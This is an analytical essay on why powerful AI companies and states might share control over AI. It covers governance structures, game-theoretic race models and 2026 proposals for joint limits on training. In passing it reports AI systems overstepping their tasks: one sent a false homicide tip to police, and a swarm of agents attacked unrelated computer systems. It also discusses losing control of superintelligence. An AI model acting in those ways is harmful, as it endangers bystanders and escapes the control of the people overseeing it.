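# Why powerful actors might give up some control in shared AI governance

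## What giving up power over AI means, and when a self-interested actor would agree

A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. Inside each company, a few people decide how quickly to make the next system more capable, which tests it must pass, what it may do for users and when to release it. Shared governance means that people outside the company, such as a regulator, a rival, a foreign government or a panel of citizens, have some real say in those decisions.

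A dominant actor is a company, founder group or state that can now make important AI decisions without anyone else's consent. Shared governance takes away some of that power, and usually requires the actor to accept the loss. Whether a purely self-interested actor would accept depends on what it gives up and what it gets in return.

### Who decides at the end of 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers the clearest view, because it had to describe its control structure before selling shares to the public in November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but the buyers got almost no say in the company's decisions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes a single special share, owned by the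 seven co-founders through a joint company, that carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide. Public shareholders split the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy. Amazon and Google hold stock with the same claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. An independent trust elects a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

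Founder control is common in the technology industry. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share. Elon Musk, whose xAI is another leading AI developer, has nearly 85% control of the rocket company SpaceX. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, cites this figure and defends such structures, arguing that a controlling owner leaves no power vacuum for a hired manager to exploit. That may be right for shareholders, but it has no bearing on people outside the company who have to live with its decisions.

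At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints every director, and its safety committee can halt a release. But *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A decision right, meaning the recognised authority to make, veto or trigger a particular decision, can also give its holder less power than it appears to. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its right to dismiss Altman. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving.

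Governments could take many of these decisions out of company hands, but the US government has mostly chosen not to. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the pact as making industry self-regulation Washington's response to a series of safety failures. All of this is voluntary, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*. But the government has kept the option of compelling companies to act. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House told AI companies that reporting such incidents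 and repairing the harm was "not optional".

So a company's consent matters as long as Washington declines to legislate. If Washington did legislate, its own consent would matter instead, because a government that takes over a company's decision becomes the dominant actor. No higher authority could compel the United States or China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would probably have to agree as well.

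Some AI leaders say they are uneasy about how few they are. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in...*, Altman told an interviewer in August 2026 that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". In the same interview, he complained about people who would trade "a lot of liberty for safety". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself. Leaders can express unease without losing anything, but they do lose something when they hand over a right, and how much they lose varies a good deal from one right to another.

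### What there is to give up

Information is the easiest thing for a powerful actor to hand over. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes their job as checking that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess its models. The evaluators can embarrass Anthropic, which has some value, but their role as described doesn't let them stop a training run.

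Advice goes a little further because it puts outsiders' opinions on the record, so the company can ignore them only in public. A veto lets outsiders block a decision but not choose what happens instead, which they can do if they have the power to make binding decisions. The right to start a process is less obvious. A company that keeps this right can follow every outside decision and still avoid unwelcome ones by never raising the question. Ownership combines a claim on profits with a vote, and a company can separate the two cleanly, as Anthropic does with its share classes.

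Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, put several of these on a single scale called the Democracy Levels. They took the idea from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, where control also passes step by step from one decision-maker to another. The scale starts with a "unilateral authority", a company or government that decides alone, and at each level a democratic process takes over one more of its roles. Their running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may go in persuading people.

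| Level | What the democratic process does | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The authority writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs the authority, which chooses when to ask and what to ask | The process yields recommendations, and the authority interprets them as it writes the rules |
| L2 | Specifies a complete decision, which takes effect by default | The process yields finished rules, and the authority applies them unless it amends or vetoes them in a way it laid down beforehand |
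| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The authority must apply the rules as they stand, unless a pre-established process finds them infeasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically, under a commitment the authority made earlier | A binding process on the rules begins whenever a condition named in advance occurs |
| L5 | Governs itself through bodies that check one another | Democratic bodies also control when and how the rules come up for revision |

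The step from L2 to L3 probably matters most to a dominant actor, because that is where it loses the final say. At L1 it risks very little, and token participation is easiest there, meaning consultation that looks like shared power but leaves every decision with the organiser. An organiser at L1 may still listen to the people it consults, but nothing obliges it to.

Levels apply to individual decisions rather than whole organisations. Ovadya and colleagues imagine a company that shares control over its releases at L2 and over the document specifying its models' behaviour at L4. Meta's Oversight Board already binds Meta on individual posts but only advises it on policy. A transfer of power can also be temporary. For example, an L3 process might be binding for two years or until a model passes some benchmark. This makes the higher levels easier to accept, because a wary actor can start with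 one narrow decision for a short time.

Some real arrangements fit the scale badly. At L2, outsiders propose rules and the company can veto them. The scale has no obvious level for the reverse, in which the company proposes and outsiders can block, although a right to block a release may be worth more than a right to draft rules. The scale also leaves out money.

### Sharing money and sharing control

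*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States might offer other countries, distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing, such as giving aid or monitored access to a model, leaves relative power roughly unchanged, while power-sharing, such as granting control rights over the most advanced systems, changes the recipients' power relative to the giver.

The large gifts that AI leaders announced in autumn 2026 are mostly forms of benefit-sharing. Anthropic put about 5% of the company into a public benefit fund, which VandeHei and Allen value at $100 billion if the company is worth $2 trillion. The fund holds non-voting stock, so the gift transfers no votes. Musk pledged a share of SpaceX to every American child, about $10.5 billion in total, which would barely reduce his control. Altman has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI through a sovereign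 wealth fund. That plan is preliminary, and whether it would share any power depends on the voting rights attached to the stake.

The boundary of power-sharing is blurry, as the essay acknowledges. A very large payment that the giver can never take back starts to look like power-sharing, because the recipient can use it to build something. Access to AI models also shares power to varying degrees. A provider can cut off a monitored online service at any time, whereas unmonitored access to the best models gives the recipient real capability. Even a formal role in governance counts as power only to the extent that the person holding it decides something.

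The distinction between sharing benefits and sharing control matters because some concessions are too large to secure with benefits alone. Suppose the United States offered China generous aid to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China would have to worry that the United States might later break the deal, keep sole control of a powerful technology and give China little in return. Only a share of control would address that worry, and only if China believed the promise to share it.

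### Moving alone, and being believed

Much of this stems from a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all held back, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. Amodei's September essay fits this pattern closely. He argues that AI companies must slow the pace at which they make models more capable, and he blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom. Anthropic took one of his three steps, embedded evaluators, on its own. Another step, limiting the rate of progress, requires the whole industry to act together, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The last step requires governments to coordinate worldwide.

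Mowshowitz finds the same division in Anthropic's prospectus. The company will let the evaluators in on its own but will not slow down on its own, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to improve AI. A cynic could call this an excuse, but one would also expect it from a company that sincerely wanted a slower race and thought that dropping out would only let someone else win.

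Even after they agree, the parties have to trust each other to comply. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because the party making it couldn't break it or would lose too much by doing so. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists ways for a state to make its promises more believable, including a record of keeping earlier ones, inspection by an international body, ratified treaties, and valuable assets held in escrow, which the state would forfeit if it cheated. It also suggests moving in small, reversible steps. For example, China might halt an AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. A reversible first step is safer to take, but it is also weaker evidence of commitment because the state can undo it.

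The essay also raises the harder problem that a state far enough ahead in AI might become able to break nearly any promise with few consequences. Other states that merely suspect this may refuse deals they would otherwise want. If that is right, promises about sharing power are most believable before anyone has a decisive lead.

### The acceptance condition

A self-interested actor will prefer sharing control to keeping it when

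*A + sG > C + D*

*A* is the expected loss that the actor avoids by sharing control, such as the loss from a lawsuit, a public backlash or a defeat by a rival, each weighted by its probability. Ovadya and colleagues think that companies could avoid considerable losses this way. *G* is the collective gain, the extra value that all parties together get from shared governance compared with each acting alone, and *s* is the fraction of it that reaches this actor. *C* is the value to the actor of the control it loses. *D* is the cost and delay of the shared process. Ovadya and colleagues grant that democratic systems can be very slow and ineffective, though they think investment can improve them. The actor must count each benefit only once, so an averted disaster that is already in *A* does not also go into *G*.

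Suppose a company is considering giving an outside body a binding say over its model releases, provided its rivals do the same. The figures here are invented and in billions of dollars. The company estimates a 5% chance of a ruinous accident, with a loss of 100. Outside checks would cut that chance to 3%, which lowers the expected loss by 2, so *A* is 2. The arrangement would also bring the whole industry a further 20, of which the company expects a quarter, so *sG* is 5. Losing the freedom to release first would cost the company 4, and running the process would cost it 1. The benefits on the left side total 7 and the costs on the right side total 5, so the company accepts.

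If the company's share of the gain falls to a tenth, the left side drops to 4 and the company refuses, although the industry as a whole would gain as much as before. The break-even share is (4 + 1 − 2) / 20, or 15%. The other companies stand to gain 18 between them, and they could bring the reluctant company back in by paying it a little more than 1, if their own costs left them enough to do so. Benefit-sharing can be used in this way to secure an agreement to share power.

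The calculation assumes that the others keep their side of the deal. In the quarter-share case, if they do so only with probability *p*, and *A* does not depend on them, the company needs 2 + 5*p* to exceed 5, so *p* must be above 60%. If it would also lose 3 by holding back while its rivals cheated, the threshold rises to 75%. A modest amount of distrust can therefore prevent a deal that would benefit the company if everyone complied, even when nobody has misjudged the gains.

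*C* also depends on an arrangement's level on the Democracy Levels. At L1, *C* is close to zero, so a company can accept for a very small benefit, and its acceptance is almost no evidence of whether it is willing to share power. From L3 upwards, *C* can be large, in which case the gains must also be large for the company to accept.

Some people value power for itself, so for them *C* is higher than the profit they would lose. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the special share would let them keep their say over the controlling vote even if they gave away 98%. They are evidently more willing to give up money than control. That could be because they value power for itself or, just as plausibly, because they believe the company's mission is safe only in their hands. The share structure would look the same in either case.

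The condition leaves out principle. An actor may give up control because it thinks nobody should hold so much, even when it stands to lose more than it gains. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, maintains that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He is a chief executive describing his own company's conduct, and Mowshowitz thinks that the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would really give up for safety. Even if Amodei is right, a company can sacrifice a great deal of its revenue and lead without giving up any of its decision rights.

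## When joint limits leave even the leader better off

For AI companies, the collective gain in the acceptance condition, *G*, would most likely come from safety. Companies that race one another take more risk than any of them would choose alone. If joint limits remove some of that risk, there is more expected value to divide, possibly enough to leave the leader better off even with a smaller share.

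In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain how the extra risk arises. Careful development takes time because a company has to test the system, study its likely effects on society and sometimes hold back a release. The delay matters most when being first is valuable. A first mover can make it expensive for customers to switch away and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before anyone else. A company with a rival close behind therefore has a reason to skimp on care, and so does the rival. If both skimp equally, neither gains ground and both face a greater chance of an accident. The leader is at risk too, since a bad enough accident could bring harsh regulation on the whole industry or physically harm everyone.

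In most industries, lawsuits, regulation and wary customers discourage companies from selling unsafe products. These pressures appear weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

All this assumes that being first is an advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be. A latecomer can copy the front-runner's research and wait until the regulations are clearer, and some scholars argue that latecomers often do better. A front-runner with a very large lead also has less reason to trade safety for speed. It can slow down without anyone's agreement, so joint limits matter most when the race is close.

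### Two games that a race could be

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate, meaning to develop AI responsibly on the understanding that others will do the same. High Trust is a company's confidence that the others will hold back. The other four factors each concern one of the four outcomes when two companies choose between holding back and racing. The table gives invented payoffs to one company in two games.

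| What happens | Factor that favours cooperation | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | Shared Upside: this outcome is very good | 3 | 4 |
| The company races and the other holds back | Low Advantage: cheating gains little | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | Shared Downside: this outcome is very bad | 2 | 2 |
| The company holds back and the other races | Low Exposure: being cheated costs little | 1 | 1 |

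In the prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Trust doesn't help, because a company would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

In the trust dilemma, the only change is that mutual restraint beats racing alone. If the other company holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Each company races only if it thinks the other probably will, so inspections that let each see what the other is doing could be enough to stop the race.

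A penalty can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If inspectors would catch a company that raced alone, and a fine would lower its payoff from 4 to 2, that company too would hold back whenever *p* was above one half. Two of the strategies that Askell and colleagues recommend work roughly this way: opening more of AI development to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards. They also recommend joint research and correcting false beliefs about the race. Correcting those beliefs can matter a great deal if companies are racing mainly because they have misread each other.

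Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states face a trust dilemma over artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They start from the assumptions of those who advocate a race, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and want above all to survive. A state that races then faces three dangers. Its adversary may attack before the project succeeds. It may lose control of a system that is, by assumption, stronger than a superpower's armed forces. If it keeps control, whoever runs the system may gain enough power at home to overwhelm democratic checks. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would prefer that nobody race, and will race only if it believes that others will.

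Joint limits leave even the leader better off only if racing alone is worse for it than mutual restraint. A dangerous race isn't enough to show this, because mutual racing is also bad in a prisoner's dilemma. The danger of attack is a reason to think racing alone is worse, since a state that races alone still frightens its adversary. Loss of control is a weaker reason, because a state with no competitor could go slowly. A state's leaders may not see gaining more power at home as a danger at all.

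Katzke and Futerman's hopes for verification also look much less realistic now. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy. But by late 2026 the most capable systems came from commercial companies, and Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its own successors was already speeding up the whole industry.

### A race in numbers

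An invented example shows how much a leader could give up without ending up worse off. Winning is worth 100, and each side loses 100 in a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the leader has a 70% chance of winning and the rival has a 30% chance. Racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and joint limits would cut that to 5%. Both sides care only about expected value (a side that disliked gambles would accept less).

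Racing is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 36 to the leader and, with 0.3 in place of 0.7, 4 to the rival. Under joint limits, a side that keeps a fraction *k* of the prize can expect 95*k* − 5. The leader therefore gains from joint limits if it keeps more than about 43% of the prize, and the rival gains if it keeps more than about 9.5%. That leaves almost half of the prize, which they can divide in any way while both still gain.

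The picture changes quickly if the limits do less for safety.

| Risk of catastrophe under joint limits | Share the leader needs | Share the rival needs | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 9% | 47% |
| 10% | 51% | 16% | 33% |
| 15% | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| 18% | 66% | 27% | 7% |

Racing is equally dangerous in every row, but the limits remove different amounts of that danger. A chief executive can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still have no selfish reason to share control if he thinks the proposed limits wouldn't work. Evidence that a particular limit would lower the risk is therefore much more useful than warnings about the size of the risk, which don't settle whether sharing control is in his interest.

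The two sides don't have to agree on the risk. If the leader thinks racing carries a risk of only 6%, against 5% under limits, it will want about 68% of the prize. A rival that still believes the original figures can easily concede this, since it needs less than a tenth. Overconfidence about winning is a harder problem. If the leader puts its own chance of winning at 70%, the rival puts its own at 60%, and limits cut the risk only to 18%, the leader will want 66% of the prize and the rival 56%, so no split can satisfy both.

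A leader that accepts joint limits may still want to break them. If it keeps 60% of the prize, the agreement is worth 52 to it. If it secretly raced while the rival held back, it might have a 95% chance of winning. Cheating would then be the better choice as long as the risk of catastrophe stayed below about 22%. In this example, the risk is 20% when both sides race flat out, and it would probably be smaller if one side cheated alone, under less pressure. The example is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and the leader will keep its word only if it faces a penalty, or at least a good chance of being caught. Katzke and Futerman in effect argue that for states the true risk of catastrophe is above 22%.

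### The proposals of autumn 2026

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying earlier in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A player in a trust dilemma would prefer this kind of conditional cooperation. But Anthropic risks nothing by saying so while nobody can verify a pause, and sceptics can read warnings like Anthropic's as business strategy, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

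Amodei went further in September and called for an industry-wide slowdown. He did so because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He wanted training to continue, but with an extra year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability. Altman and Musk agreed within days that development needed to slow. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman also said that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had promised to do.

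Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, doubted that this was a turning point, because other forces were still pushing for acceleration. The White House was one of them. Basu summed up the terms of its September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls and audits among those terms. These check how carefully a company builds, and a company can pass all of them without slowing down.

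A proposal from OpenAI came closer to limiting capability itself. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree to stop training at a set point until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. He proposed defining that point by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. Developers usually report its logarithm, the loss, which is lower when prediction is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

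Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles. The first is that limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a company should have to show it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules must be shared, or cautious companies would fall behind.

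OpenAI has already given up some information by publishing its scores, which Pachocki acknowledged shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz thanks the company for accepting this real disadvantage. Under the November proposal, OpenAI would also give up the freedom to train past a threshold whenever it liked. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until somebody settles those questions, each company judges its own compliance and keeps its decision rights.

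Amodei's plan would make compliance easier to check, because embedded evaluators could see whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace. In November he added an outline for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. A binding law of that kind would take away the right of Anthropic and its American rivals to set their own pace.

### What a limit that binds everyone costs the leader

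OpenAI says that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. These statements are consistent because OpenAI paused alone, while Amodei is talking about everyone slowing at once. Both OpenAI and Amodei have a stake in how the public sees their companies, and neither gives a figure for the cost.

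A speed limit that slows every company in proportion leaves their order unchanged, but a ceiling stops the leader first and lets the others keep advancing until they reach it too. Suppose that in the race example a ceiling lasts long enough for the rival to catch up completely, so that the leader's chance of the prize falls from 70% to 50%. If the limits hold the risk of catastrophe at 5%, the leader is still better off, because it needs only a 43% chance of the prize to gain from them. If they hold the risk at 18%, the leader needs a 66% chance, so it loses more from the ceiling than it gains from the extra safety.

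OpenAI's ceiling would rise as safeguards improved, which could reduce the loss for a leader that was also good at safety but would do little for one that was ahead only in capability.

Even the choice of measure can favour one company over another. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more fragments, or tokens, per word than OpenAI's do. If a passage holds 100 units of total surprise for two equally good models, a model that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, and one that splits it into 125 has a loss of 0.8. A limit on loss per token that ignored this difference would therefore stop an Anthropic model sooner than an equally capable OpenAI model. Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, so the companies could correct for this, but they would have to negotiate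 the correction, with each knowing which version suited it.

A leader gives up much more under a limit that leaves out a serious rival. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown in which the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe, and Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. For agreements with such states, he suggests a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent, and says going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". That seems right if both sides slow down. But Amodei ranks this agreement as harder to reach than a ban on obviously dangerous uses or joint testing before release, and a state that slowed while its rival cheated could lose a great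 deal.

### How sharing can make the result worse

Joint limits might make AI more dangerous, rather than safer as assumed so far, if they cover the wrong thing. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to OpenAI on 4 December that a cap on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, would push companies to scale up reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. He thinks this may be the more dangerous path. His evidence, as The Rupture Brief reports, is that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The comparison shows that a model can improve a lot with little change in pretraining loss, but not that the later improvement is more dangerous. If Kaplan is right about that too, a cap on pretraining alone could leave the leader worse off, whatever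 its share of the prize.

Rivals can also benefit from an agreement that doesn't make anyone safer. Suppose the joint limits in the race example leave the risk of catastrophe at 20%, but weaker competition lets the companies charge more and raises the prize from 100 to 130. The leader now needs about 54% and the rival about 23%, so they can easily strike a deal at their customers' expense. Companies' willingness to accept joint limits is therefore poor evidence that the limits benefit anyone else. Altman and Brockman themselves write that competition gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

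The Sherman Act, an American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and it may block useful agreements as well as harmful ones. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering their purpose. Felstead argues that courts could treat a joint pause this way because it is formally an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

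The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the problem is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but there is also little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses are easier to defend, though one company's failed test still stops another company's work.

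Commitments, inspections and penalties would make the companies' prisoner's dilemma more manageable, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an unlawful agreement existed. Pleading safety may not help, because the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic AI risks more leniently, but a company's lawyers may not want to spend years testing that in court with triple damages at stake. Obeying a statute isn't a conspiracy, so a law that obliged every leading developer to stop at the same threshold would largely remove the problem.

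Altman has said that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption before it addresses safety. That is true of evaluators and anything else a company can do alone, but it is much less clear for common limits, the part of OpenAI's plan that depends on its rivals.

Shared decisions also take time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. The race example gives a rough idea of how much delay an agreement can withstand. If limits cut the risk of catastrophe to 5%, delay could destroy almost half of the prize and some split would still satisfy both sides. If they cut it only to 18%, losing about 7% of the prize would rule out any such split. Companies can avoid some of the delay by agreeing in advance on the test results that trigger a pause, so that nobody has to convene a meeting in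 an emergency. A standing body would still have to update the tests as models changed.

Vetoes slow decisions further. If five parties each support a sensible decision nine times out of ten, independently of one another, all five will agree only 59% of the time. With ten parties, the figure is 35%. The harm depends on what happens when they disagree. If a limit stays in place until everyone agrees to lift it, vetoes lead to more caution, but medicines are delayed and other benefits are lost. Vetoes let the race continue if a limit applies only once everyone agrees to impose it.

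A party with a veto can also use it to bargain. In the race example, the rival could refuse every release until the leader handed over nearly all of the 47% left to divide, leaving the leader barely better off than if it had raced. A leader that expects this has good reason to prefer a narrow veto, such as one that rivals can use only when a model has failed an agreed safety test. Majority voting would prevent one rival from blocking releases alone, but it would let several rivals together outvote the leader.

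## Agreeing to share before anyone knows who will win

The two sides in the race example cared only about expected value, so both could gain from joint limits only if the limits made AI safer. Most people also dislike gambling with things that matter to them. An actor that dislikes such gambles has a reason to share power even if sharing makes nobody safer, because an agreement made before the race is decided would leave it with some power if it lost.

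In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply this argument to the United States and China. They think AI will probably take over much of scientific research and compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They suggest that, before this happens, the two countries could agree that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should want this deal because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of controlling everything.

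### What a sure share is worth

The argument assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each additional share of resources is worth less than the one before. The first tenth of the world's resources would make a country rich and fairly safe, while the last tenth would add little. Economists express this with a utility function, which converts a share *x* into the value an actor places on it. A simple choice is *u(x)* = √*x*, which makes a quarter of the resources worth half as much as all of them.

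If an actor values a share *y* at √*y*, a 20% chance of everything and an 80% chance of nothing is worth 0.2 × √1 + 0.8 × √0 = 0.2. A sure share is worth the same when √*y* = 0.2, so *y* is 4%. The actor should therefore accept any sure share above 4%. A sure 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, more than twice as much as the gamble.

More generally, an actor whose chance of winning is *p* should accept any guaranteed share above *p*². If the odds are 60 to 40, the leader should accept anything above 36% and the rival anything above 16%. These minimums add up to 52%, which leaves 48% to bargain over. If they divide power 60–40, in line with the odds, the leader's value rises from 0.6 to 0.77 and the rival's from 0.4 to 0.63.

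The square root is a cautious choice by the standards of research on money. The usual measure of dislike for gambles, the index of relative risk aversion, is 0 for someone who cares only about expected value and 0.5 for the square root. MacAskill and Moorhouse put most people above 1, and they note that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. At 1.4, the leader would settle for about 6% and the rival for about 3%, supposing that a loser would otherwise keep 1%. (The calculation needs some such floor, because at an index of 1 or more any chance of ending up with nothing is infinitely bad.)

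But these estimates describe how people feel about money, and power may be different, because votes have thresholds. Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the general vote, and falling to 49.9% would reduce their control more than losing the next ten percentage points. An actor that needs a majority to get anything done might well prefer a 20% chance of full control to a guaranteed 20% share. Two states that care only about being ahead of each other have nothing to trade, since whatever one gains in rank the other loses. And a founder who wants to remake the world may think that twice the resources would do twice the good.

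That founder's utility is linear, *u(x)* = *x*, so a sure share is no better than a gamble with the same expected share. At odds of 60 to 40, the leader wants at least 60% and the rival at least 40%. Only a 60–40 split satisfies both, and neither gains from it, so having to spend even a little time or money on negotiating would prevent a deal. They could still have a reason to agree if sharing lowered the risk of catastrophe.

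Overconfidence shrinks the range of deals both sides would accept, even with square-root utility, and people who stake a company or a country on winning a race are probably prone to it. If the leader puts its own chance at 70% and the rival puts its own at 50%, they need shares of at least 49% and 25%, which leaves 26% to bargain over. At 80% and 60%, they need 64% and 36%, which leaves nothing. A deal is therefore still possible with a fair amount of overconfidence under square-root utility, whereas linear utility rules one out whenever the two estimates add up to more than 100%.

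### Why the offer expires

The same formula shows what happens as the race becomes less uncertain. Both sides know the odds in this table and have square-root utility.

| Leader's chance of winning | Share the leader needs | Share the rival needs | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

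In the last row, the winner already has everything, and the loser would accept almost any share but has nothing to offer in return. Anything the winner hands over is a pure loss, so a self-interested winner has no reason to make the deal, even if it would have wanted the same deal a few years earlier.

A leader with an 80% chance of winning still has good reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such a leader could promise to share power and benefits with the countries behind it. In return, those countries would agree to let it keep its lead, and it could use the time to slow down. They think agreements within countries also need to be made before it is clear who will win. Today almost everyone in the United States might agree that no small group should be able to seize the government. As it becomes clearer who could use AI to do so, the people in that position will work harder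 to protect it. Machine-learning researchers can now refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, but they would lose most of that influence once AI could do their jobs.

Treaties can take years to negotiate, so the two sides may have to start while the outcome still looks uncertain. They also have to trust each other to keep the agreement. Suppose they agree on a 60–40 split, and the rival would keep its word but expects the leader to break it. The rival would then hold 40% of power if it won and nothing if it lost, which is worth 0.4 × √0.4, or about 0.25, compared with 0.4 without the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible is very challenging, and whether anyone could hold a winner to its word is a separate problem.

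### Courts as insurance for politicians

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this argument about constitutions in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Self-interested people can agree on rules, they argued, because they choose them before they know which side they will be on in later decisions, much as card players can agree on fair rules before the deal. Someone who may be in the majority on roads and the minority on schools has a selfish reason to want protection for minorities, up to the point where the difficulty of getting more people to agree outweighs the benefit. Wins and losses also partly even out over many decisions, but an actor in a race to superintelligence can't count on that, because the race may happen only once.

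Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, argues that the politicians who write constitutions want insurance against losing power, so they create courts that can strike down even their own laws. A party that may soon be in opposition wants a court that can restrain the next government. It will accept one if the probability of losing office, multiplied by the average harm from losing it, exceeds the harm from having judges who don't do what the party wants.

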